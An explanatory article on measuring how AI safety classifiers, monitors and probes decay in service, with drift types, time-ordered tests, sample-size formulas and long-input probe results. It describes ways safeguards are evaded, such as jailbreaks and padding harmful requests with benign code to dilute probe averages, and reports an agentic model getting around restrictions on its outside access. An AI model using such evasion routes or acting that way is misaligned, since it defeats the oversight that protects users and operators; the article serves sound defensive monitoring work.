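# How long safety classifiers, monitors and filters keep working: measuring drift, estimating lifetime and accounting for each layer

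## What these safeguards do and why their performance changes

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to decline dangerous requests. Some users find ways around this training, so developers typically add separate programs, called safeguard components, that read the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity. A component can block an item, flag it for a human reviewer or escalate it to a stricter check. When traffic passes through several components in series, each one is called a layer.

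Developers measure a component's error rate before release, but that measurement goes out of date. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for real-world dynamics. They list detecting drift among the difficulties practitioners still face.

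### Classifiers, monitors and filters

The three names overlap, and engineers often build a monitor out of a classifier. A rough division goes by what the component inspects.

A classifier typically judges requests and replies. The AI developer Anthropic uses one, a smaller AI system, to detect requests for risky biological work sent to its model Claude Fable 5. When the classifier detects such a request, the service sends it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

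A monitor watches what a model does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands and edits files on a user's computer. In auto mode, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, then allows or blocks the command before it runs. File reads and edits inside the project skip this check. A layer's coverage is the share of relevant traffic it inspects.

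A filter screens a model's output, often using fixed rules. Meta's CodeShield, for example, scans model-written code for insecure patterns such as weak cryptographic functions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that such tools are fast and give the same result for the same input, but can miss problems that depend on context.

Some components use the guarded model's internal computations. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Because the model has already computed these numbers, running a probe takes very little extra computation.

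### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers and probes give each item a score, say between 0 and 1, that is higher when the item is more likely to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the component acts on every item that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also stops more innocent users. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this band a "safety margin", and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

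One common way to choose the threshold is to first decide how often the classifier may refuse ordinary users. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several of their classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's live traffic. It was a cascade, in which a layer that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious items to a layer that uses more. The first layer can have a low threshold because a false alarm there only leads to a second check.

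This procedure uses only harmless traffic, so it determines how the component affects innocent users but not how much harm gets through, today or in a year.

### Two error rates

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that a component lets through, also known as the false negative rate. Recall is one minus the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. With a score *s* and a threshold *t*:

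- miss rate = P(*s* < *t*, given that the item is harmful)
- false positive rate = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given that the item is harmless)

In a hypothetical example, a classifier sees 100,000 harmless and 200 harmful requests in its first week. Six months later, it sees the same traffic plus 100 harmful requests in a new style that all score below the threshold.

| | First week | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
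| Harmful, blocked | 180 | 180 |
| Harmful, passed | 20 | 120 |
| Harmless, blocked | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless, passed | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| All blocked items | 280 | 280 |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |

A classifier's miss rate can quadruple while its false positive rate stays the same, even if nobody changes the threshold. The miss rate is calculated from the scores of harmful items, and the false positive rate from the scores of harmless ones. If harmful items start to score lower and harmless items score as before, only the miss rate rises.

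A miss rate therefore applies to the particular set of harmful items on which it was measured. When Anthropic first tested auto mode, the monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from its own staff. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions, but 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle data out. If the dangerous actions in service changed from the artificial kind to the real kind, the miss rate would roughly triple with no change to the monitor. With only 52 cases, the 95% interval for the 17% figure runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic later strengthened the monitor and measured a 7% miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) warns against treating that figure as the miss rate on real traffic.

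### What makes the error rates move

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a developer used to build or test a component and the data it now receives. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time in service, together with the resulting change in error rates. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the data has changed. They write *x* for the item and *y* for its correct label, which here is harmful or harmless.

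Harmless traffic changes as a service gains new users and uses. If hospitals adopt a chatbot that mostly programmers had used, nurses' questions about overdoses may score high and raise the false positive rate. This is covariate shift, which *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines as a change in P(*x*) while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. Here, the mix of questions changes while the correct label for any given question stays the same. Covariate shift can also raise the miss rate indirectly, because an operator who sees too many nurses blocked may raise the threshold to bring the false positive rate back to 0.1%, which lets more harmful requests through.

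The share of traffic that is harmful can also change while the harmful requests look the same as before. This is prior shift, a change in P(*y*) alone. For example, a rival service might close and its abusers move over, doubling the number of harmful requests. In the first week of the table, doubling the harmful requests to 400 would mean 360 blocked and 40 passed. Twice as many harmful requests would get through, yet the miss rate would still be 10% and the false positive rate 0.1%. Precision, the share of blocked items that really were harmful, would rise from 64% to 78% although the classifier is no better than it was. Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that precision and accuracy depend on how common each class is, whereas recall and its counterpart for harmless items do not. The miss rate is therefore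 a better gauge than precision of how well a component is working. But it is independent of how common harmful requests are only while the mix within the harmful class stays the same, and newcomers with different aims would change that mix.

In concept drift, P(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same item now has a different correct label. For a safeguard, the usual cause is a new policy. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier to allow everyday health questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, and retrained the classifier to match. If it had kept the old classifier, every block of such a question would have been an error under the new rules, even if users were typing the same things as before. When a policy instead forbids something new, items that the old classifier was right to pass become misses. More such changes are likely, since Anthropic publishes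 a list of the cybersecurity uses that its classifiers should block or allow and says that the classifiers may change with feedback and experience.

Attackers adapt to whatever a component blocks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Amazon researchers reported one that got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within days of the model's launch in June 2026. A new jailbreak is also covariate shift, since a disguised harmful request is still harmful. Ordinary changes in language may push scores up or down, but attackers keep the variants that pass, so their changes push the scores of harmful items down. The benchmark *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measures how well detectors perform as both jailbreaks and harmless requests change.

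Finally, the developer may replace the guarded model. A probe trained on one version's activations generally needs retraining for the next, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, because activations may not represent the same things in the new model. A classifier that reads only text avoids this problem, but the new model may write replies in a style absent from the classifier's training data.

### Why nobody notices

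None of these changes produces an error message. Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no sign of it until true labels arrive. A true label is a trustworthy judgement, such as a human reviewer's, of whether an item was harmful. Safety systems seldom receive these labels in real time, so a periodic offline test may reveal the problem only days or weeks later.

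Banks also wait for labels, learning of a fraud they missed when the customer disputes the charge, perhaps weeks later. Operators of safeguards often don't get even this delayed report, because a user who wanted a harmful answer and received it has no reason to complain. The complaints they do get come from harmless users whom the safeguard blocked.

Review procedures can worsen the imbalance. Prati and de Faria describe lenders who find out whether accepted applicants repay, but never whether rejected applicants would have. A safety team that reviews only flagged items has the reverse problem. It learns enough about the items the component stopped to calculate precision, but nothing about the items it let through.

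The volume of blocked traffic doesn't help much either. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that missed harm is counted as passed traffic, so it doesn't change the block count. The table shows 280 blocked items in both columns. If the attackers had replaced their old methods with the new one, the count would have fallen, and a manager could easily have mistaken this for a decline in abuse.

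A component can stop working without anyone noticing. Leong tested monitors built on reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer, and limited them to 16 tokens (word fragments). Three of the models returned no valid score in 100 attempts. Software that treats an empty reply as a default score would continue as if the check had happened.

### Error ceiling and service lifetime

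Every component misses something, so a component counts as fit for service if its miss rate, at a fixed false positive rate, is no higher than a set limit called the error ceiling. The false positive rate has to be fixed because an operator can nearly always reduce misses by lowering the threshold and blocking more innocent users. For example, the classifier Anthropic introduced in response to the June 2026 bypass stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

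The right ceiling depends on what would happen without the component. Anthropic argues that auto mode's 17% miss rate is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise let the agent run unchecked, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every command.

Sandoval and Topcu use a related standard, in which the deployer commits to a minimum adherence, the share of all verdicts that agree with the deployer's written policy. Adherence covers both kinds of error in one figure, but it barely changes with the miss rate when harm is rare. In the table, it falls only from 99.88% to 99.78% as the miss rate rises from 10% to 40%, which is a good reason to state the ceiling as a miss rate.

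Service lifetime is the time from deployment until the miss rate first exceeds the error ceiling. If the ceiling for the classifier in the table were 20%, its service lifetime would have ended during those six months. The two columns don't show when, because that depends on how performance declined over the period.

In gradual decay, the miss rate rises slowly. If a classifier's miss rate starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point a month, it reaches a ceiling of 20% after ten months, and a team that measures it regularly can predict when that will happen. Slow changes in language and in the mix of harms tend to cause this kind of decay. In sudden failure, the miss rate jumps with no earlier trend from which to predict it. A new policy or a new guarded model can make a component unfit on the day the change takes effect.

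*JailbreaksOverTime* describes how users discover a jailbreak technique, share it, and then adopt it at scale. On the day of discovery, a safeguard may miss nearly every request that uses the technique, but its overall miss rate rises only as the technique spreads.

An operator can manage gradual decay by measuring performance at intervals and scheduling a replacement. The damage from a sudden failure depends mostly on how long it goes unnoticed, and a monthly check will find it about two weeks late on average. A decay rate estimated from months without sudden failures also predicts service lifetime poorly if a single widely shared jailbreak could push the component past its ceiling within days.

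## Measuring how fast a safeguard decays

A team can estimate how a new safeguard component might perform in a year without waiting that long. It builds a version using only data from before a past date, then tests that version on data from after that date. Malware researchers developed this kind of test, and others have since used it on jailbreak detectors.

### The time-ordered test

The test needs harmful and harmless items with dates and correct labels. It has five steps:

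1. Sort the items by date and divide them into periods, such as months.
2. Train the component on the earliest period, holding back some of that period's items.
3. Choose a threshold that gives the desired false positive rate, say 0.1%, on the held-back harmless items.
4. Freeze the model and the threshold, and score every later period.
5. Plot the miss rate and the false positive rate for each period.

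A decay curve plots the miss rate over time. It is easy to read if the false positive rate stays at 0.1%, but that rate often changes. For example, if people start to write differently, the scores of both harmful and harmless items might fall. With a frozen threshold, the miss rate would then rise while the false positive rate dropped, and the operator could reverse much of the rise in misses by lowering the threshold.

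To find out how much, the tester can draw a second curve, picking a new threshold for each period so that 0.1% of that period's harmless items score above it. This curve shows how the component performs when its operator keeps the false positive rate constant, so it is the one to compare with an error ceiling, while the frozen-threshold curve shows how the component performs when nobody adjusts it.

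### Why a random split hides decay

Developers more often shuffle their data before dividing it. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the shuffled data into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. The training and test data then cover the same dates. If an attack first appeared in October, the component is trained on some examples of it before being tested on the rest, whereas in deployment it would face the attack without having been trained on any.

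Malware detectors can score much lower when they are tested on apps newer than their training data. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of which were malware. DREBIN's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) was 0.91 in ten-fold cross-validation, but 0.58 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. MaMaDroid's score fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

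Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test, two of which concern dates. All training items must be older than all test items. Harmful and harmless items must also come from the same period, because otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. For example, if all the malware in a collection predates some Android function, any app that uses the function looks harmless.

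The last condition is that the test data must contain a realistic share of malware, because F1 includes precision and so rises with that share. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from an experiment with 86% malware. A safeguard test that reports miss rates and false positive rates doesn't need this condition, so it can include a much higher share of harmful items than real traffic does.

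### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* applies the time-ordered test to jailbreak detectors, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The researchers would have preferred user traffic from AI companies, but privacy restrictions made that unavailable, so they combined three public sources.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. Each template has a blank for the harmful request, or payload. The researchers extracted 76 suitable templates and their net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) from 188 archived snapshots of the site. They used linear interpolation to estimate net votes for the days between snapshots.

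Votes don't measure how often people used a template, so the researchers simulated its use. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day, and each draw was equally likely to represent a novice or an experienced user. Novices picked a template with probability proportional to its net votes. Experienced users followed trends, so they picked a template with probability proportional to how fast its net votes were growing.

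Suppose there are only two templates. Template A has 300 net votes and gains 5 a day, while template B has 100 and gains 15. A novice picks A 75% of the time and an experienced user picks B 75% of the time, so with equal numbers of each, each template makes up half of that day's expected draws. A template joins the draw only from the day its net votes peaked, when the researchers assumed it became widely known.

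Roughly 900 more jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites. Its labels were unreliable, so the researchers checked 2,674 prompts, largely by hand, and kept about a third. They added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

The harmless requests come from WildChat and cover the same months. WildChat is unfiltered, so the researchers sent each request to a language model and inspected the 1,200 that drew toxic replies. They found 54 more jailbreaks.

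*JailbreaksOverTime* tested a jailbreak detector made by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, on the first month of data. The paper reports that, without retraining, the detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The 5.5% applies at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the same detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks in the final month. Retraining the detector every week kept its miss rate at about 0.3%.

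These percentages are based on few missed jailbreaks. The dataset has about 360 jailbreaks per 28 days, so 0.2% is roughly one missed jailbreak and 5.5% is about 20. Because most of the data repeats 76 templates with different payloads, two or three popular templates could account for most of those 20. The researchers also measured the month-by-month decline with a single training run. When they repeated the training ten times, the detection rate over the whole period was 95.8%, give or take 2 percentage points. The miss rate probably did rise, but exactly how fast is uncertain.

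The data covers only handwritten, single-message jailbreaks that are universal, meaning they work with any payload. It also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't tailor their prompts to it. Other attacks can be much harder to catch. Even the version the researchers retrained weekly caught only 9% of prompts from AutoDAN and 12% from GCG, two programs that generate jailbreaks automatically.

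The researchers also assume that the correct label of a prompt never changes, which excludes the effect of new policies. Their data is from 2023, before AI agents were widely used.

Llama 3.2's original training text may also have included discussion of the jailbreaks in the test, since Meta released the model in September 2024, nine months after the last test data. A detector built in March 2023 would not have had this advantage and might have decayed faster. The same problem affects any time-ordered test of a component built on a recent language model.

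### Area Under Time

To compare decay curves, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a single number called Area Under Time (AUT):

AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*x*ₖ) + *f*(*x*ₖ₊₁)] / 2, summed over *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Here *f* is a performance measure such as recall or F1, *N* is the number of periods and *f*(*x*ₖ) is the performance in period *k*. The formula averages the performance in each pair of neighbouring periods and then averages the results. A detector that is perfect in every period has an AUT of 1.

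Suppose a component's recall over five months is 98%, 94%, 90%, 86% and 82%. The averages of neighbouring months are 96%, 92%, 88% and 84%. They add up to 3.60, and dividing by 4 gives an AUT of 0.90. The table compares this component with two other hypothetical ones that have the same AUT.

| Miss rate in month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | AUT of recall | First month above a 15% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
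| No decay | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.90 | None |
| Gradual decay | 2% | 6% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 0.90 | 5 |
| Sudden failure | 2% | 2% | 2% | 20% | 30% | 0.90 | 4 |

By month 5, the component that failed suddenly is missing three times as much as the one that didn't decay. AUT doesn't distinguish between them because it is an average over the whole test.

Pooling the data from all months so far has a similar effect. If each month has the same number of harmful items, the pooled miss rate of the component that fails suddenly is 11.2% in month 5, well below the ceiling. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore recommend calculating performance separately for each period.

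A long-term average can hide which detector works best early on. In their own results, the AUT of F1 over 24 months was 0.64 for a deep neural network, 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid, but DREBIN was ahead for the first few months. A team that replaces its detector every quarter might therefore do better with DREBIN. The software in the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), lets researchers compare detectors over a chosen window, such as the next three months.

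F1 also doesn't show which kind of error has grown, so for a safeguard the AUT of recall is more informative than the AUT of F1. For all three detectors, the AUT of precision was between 0.75 and 0.78, but the AUT of recall was 0.48 for DREBIN, 0.20 for MaMaDroid and 0.53 for the neural network. MaMaDroid missed 80% of the malware on average, although about three quarters of the apps it flagged were malware.

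### Longer records from malware detection

Malware researchers have more than a decade of dated samples, which show what shapes a detector's decay curve can take. The decay rates don't carry over to safeguards for language models, because apps and prompts change in different ways.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four common types of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing. These are the results for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees:

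| Test data | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013–14 | Under 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The false positive rate halved, so a lower threshold would have caught some of the missed malware, but not all of it, because the scores had become less informative. The AUC, the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, fell from 0.996 in the held-back months to 0.74 in 2016–17 and 0.78 in 2018–25.

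F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered in 2019–2022 and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Haque and colleagues suggest that the apps of 2019–2022 had drifted less from the training data. Such recoveries complicate forecasts, because a straight line fitted to the drop from 2016 to 2017 would have been badly wrong about the following years. A recovery doesn't extend a component's service lifetime, which ends when the component first breaches its ceiling.

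How fast a detector decays also depends on the data. Haque and colleagues trained a LightGBM classifier on 2012 apps from API Graph, an older collection of Android apps. The classifier missed 22% of malware from 2013 and 48% from 2014. Its miss rate then levelled off, averaging 45% over 2015–2018.

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether malware detectors last longer when they inspect something other than an app's code. It described each of 858,859 apps by its code and declared permissions, by its behaviour when run in isolation, and by which of its functions call one another. Detection worsened sharply over time with all three. LightGBM's F1 fell from 92% to 36% with code features, from 85% to 25% with behaviour and from 92% to 30% with function calls. The best combination still fell from 93% to 48%. Scarcer malware in some later years may explain part of the decline,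 since F1 depends on how common malware is.

Malware classifiers can decay even when no new kinds of malware appear. *AndroTruth* (2025) describes a test of programs that sort malware into families of related samples. The programs did much worse on later data than in a random split, even though the later data contained only families that were also in the training data. The earliest splits left little data for training, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

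A detector that isn't trained on past malware might avoid the problem. *Moirae* (2026) presents one that judges each app by its behaviour. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while the accuracy of CL-Malware, a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92% to 62%. But although its accuracy on the 2021 apps was about 91%, the *Moirae* detector's recall was only about 77%, so it missed nearly a quarter of the malware.

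### Decay without attackers

Models can also become less accurate over time when nobody is trying to evade them. An early systematic study, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets. The models predicted numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature or the delay of a flight. The researchers repeatedly picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year and divided its error at some later date by its error at the time of training. They found degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs.

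Vela and colleagues deliberately chose data without abrupt changes, so their result is good evidence that models can degrade even when their data looks stable. But the 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of AI models fail, and it doesn't measure how fast they decline. The patterns ranged from slow growth in error to a sudden breakdown after a long period of good predictions. None of the models was a security classifier. The combinations also overlap heavily, since 26 of the 32 datasets cover flight delays at 15 airports or the prices of 11 stocks.

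Decay also depended on the type of model. On the same weather data, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout. So a team that replaces its classifier with a different type can't assume the old decay curve still applies.

The random start dates are worth copying because a single start date may fall just before a quiet spell or a wave of new attacks. The frozen detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* had only one start date, so that experiment can't show whether 2023 was typical.

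### When the data has no dates

Most public collections of jailbreaks have no dates, so they cannot be used for a time-ordered test. A partial substitute is to test the component on a data source that was not used to develop it.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used leave-one-dataset-out testing on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. Fomin trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

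Probes on the language model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. The chance that a malicious prompt scores lower than a harmless one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower in leave-one-dataset-out testing than in cross-validation.

One likely reason is that many of the datasets are easy to recognise. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe that recognises a dataset by its formatting can get the label right without detecting any attack. Fomin trained a separate classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the AUC, and Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap.

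Results varied widely around the averages. For six datasets, Fomin could compare accuracy on a dataset's own test items with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The drop ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points. Models differed most on InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections, where the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% and the probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how much performance drops on an unfamiliar source, but not how quickly it would drop in service. An 8-point loss could correspond to one month of drift or five years. The training data may even contain newer attacks than the test data does.

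Fomin adds that the method understates the problem if the datasets were built in similar ways, and that it doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. A team that knows when each dataset was published could train only on the older ones and test on the newer ones. This would put the attacks in rough chronological order, although some circulate for months before anyone publishes them in a dataset.

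### Choosing the threshold, the periods and the sample

The harmless data used to set a threshold should resemble real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several jailbreak detectors on 200 tidy, purpose-written instructions, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. On prompts from real users, one detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the language model it was guarding.

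Resetting MTK's threshold for the model Llama-2 using real users' prompts cut its average detection rate across twelve types of attack from 96.5% to 57.0%, although neither the detector nor the attacks had changed. A team that switched to realistic harmless data halfway through a time-ordered test could easily mistake such a fall for decay.

Small changes in the threshold can matter just as much. Tehabsim and colleagues tested attacks that add a specially chosen string to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, but all of them at 7.6%. The decay curve is therefore worth plotting at two or three false positive rates.

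The AUC can't replace this check. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for the same type of attack but caught only 0.2% of those attacks at the threshold in use. A separate curve for each type of attack would expose a failure like this, which an overall miss rate can hide.

Measuring over long periods makes sudden failures look smaller. Suppose a component misses every request that uses a new jailbreak, and the jailbreak makes up 30% of harmful traffic for one week before it disappears. The miss rate would rise by about 30 percentage points on a weekly curve, but only about 7.5 points on a monthly one.

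Short periods contain fewer items, so their miss rates fluctuate more by chance. Pendlebury and colleagues recommend using the shortest period that still has enough data, which as a rule of thumb means at least 1,000 items. But the miss rate is calculated only from harmful items, and if 10% of apps are malware, a period with 1,000 apps has only 100 of them.

A standard formula gives the number of harmful items needed in each of two periods to detect a rise in the miss rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂:

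*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With this many items, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

| Rise in miss rate | Harmful items needed per period |
|---|---|
| From 5% to 20% | About 70 |
| From 5% to 10% | About 430 |
| From 5% to 6% | About 8,200 |

A hundred harmful items a month are thus enough to notice a collapse, but not a doubling from 5% to 10%.

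The formula is valid only if the items are independent, and jailbreaks often aren't. If 430 prompts come from ten templates with 43 payloads each, a component that fails on one template may miss all 43 of its prompts, which raises the miss rate by 10 percentage points. The number of different templates then matters more than the number of prompts. A team with few templates can combine several months of data to track gradual decay, and test each new template separately as soon as it appears.

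## Testing a safeguard against changes in the model and its use

A decay curve shows how a component performs as changes build up over months. Other changes happen in a single day, often because the company running the service made them. The company may replace the guarded model, accept longer documents or give a monitor less computing power, and any of these could immediately push a component past its error ceiling. Because the company knows about these changes beforehand, it can test the component under the new conditions before users encounter them.

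### Listing the changes to test

The team can start by recording the conditions of the component's last test, including how long the test items were, how many messages they contained, which languages they used, and whether people or machines wrote them. The record also includes the version of the guarded model, the component's threshold and settings, and how software converts the component's output into a decision. If a planned change would take the service outside these conditions, the component needs a new test. For example, if the longest item in the last test had 10,000 tokens, a plan to accept documents of 500,000 tokens requires a new test.

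Release schedules and suppliers' notices cover most planned changes. Other changes have no set date but are likely enough to prepare for. For example, users of a coding agent will probably give it longer tasks as it improves, and users of a chatbot may paste in more text that another AI wrote.

A regression test is a test that software engineers repeat after every change to check that nothing has stopped working. OpenAI reports using regression tests in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, to check that the model resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

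### Comparing performance before and after

To see what a change does, the team runs the same labelled items through the service with and without the change. The component's old score is not enough for this comparison. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that scores from its earlier reports are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, datasets and grading methods change.

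Using the same items also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose a component misses 25 of 500 harmful items before a change and 40 after it. If these were two separate samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. But the team can also see which results changed. Say the component now misses 25 items that it used to catch, and catches 10 that it used to miss. If the change had no real effect, each of those 35 items would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

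*z* = (25 − 10) / √(25 + 10) ≈ 2.5

A split this uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The 25 newly missed items are also worth reading because they may have something in common.

The choice of test items can favour the new version. OpenAI tested several models on a fixed set of jailbreaks, and its older models did worse than Astra, which the company says is expected because the attacks were designed to beat the older models. If a team fills its test set with the old component's failures, almost any replacement will look like an improvement. The set also needs items that the old component caught, and some new attacks. OpenAI generated half of its jailbreaks with an attack program that it hadn't used in training Astra.

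### Longer inputs

A component that works well on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on the results to develop the probes it now uses in its public Gemini services.

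The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose every token in a 100-token harmful request scores +4, every token of ordinary code scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. The request alone averages +4, so the probe flags it. If the user adds 900 tokens of ordinary code, the average becomes (400 − 900)/1,000 = −0.5, and the probe no longer flags the prompt.

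An attention probe calculates a weighted average and learns to give more weight to tokens that seem relevant. But the weights have to add up to 1, so in a prompt with hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, the small weights on those tokens can together exceed the weights on the harmful ones.

Kramár and colleagues' remedy was the MultiMax probe, which has several scoring rules, called heads. It adds up the highest token score from each head. Extra harmless text can't lower a head's highest score unless it changes the scores of the harmful tokens.

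Extra text can raise a maximum, though. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger one 0.1% of the time, but a 900,000-token prompt would trigger one 59% of the time. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, so a single odd token has less influence.

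| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe (ten-token runs) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
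| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as classifier | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

On short attacks, the attention probe was nearly as good as the selected probe, so a test with only short prompts would not have revealed its weakness on long ones. Language models used as classifiers can also fail on long attacks. Flash Lite missed more than half of them. Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed its weakness but made training 22 times as expensive.

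These miss rates were not all measured at the same false positive rate. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of errors, in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. A team with a limit on false positives would need to compare the probes at that limit.

The way they divided their data is worth copying. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, set the thresholds on short prompts, and kept long prompts and jailbreaks for the final test. The ordinary training prompts came from one Google product, while the ordinary test prompts were coding prompts from another. Each test result therefore shows how a probe handles a particular kind of change.

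The researchers created the long prompts artificially by surrounding short requests with open-source code. The harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. They put harmful requests at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code. Real users may spread a harmful request across a document, which could be harder to detect with ten-token runs.

### Conversations and long tasks

Harm that emerged gradually was harder to catch. Kramár and colleagues generated conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several messages. The selected probe missed 26% of them, although its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. A service that starts remembering earlier conversations therefore needs separate tests for gradual escalation and for length.

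AI agents pose a similar problem, because a monitor that judges one action at a time may approve every step of a harmful sequence. OpenAI encountered this with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't revealed, including getting around restrictions on its access to outside systems. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session.

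Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the remaining misses low in severity. Such replays are a natural regression test, but each situation needs more than one run. The model makes random choices and the team can't recreate its surroundings perfectly, so it may behave well in a replay, which then doesn't show whether the monitor would catch the misbehavior.

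### Sending doubtful cases to a language model

No classifier in the Gemini study did best on every kind of prompt, so Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade of a probe and a language model. The probe allows prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, and the language model decides the cases in between. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, everything the first layer flags gets a second check.

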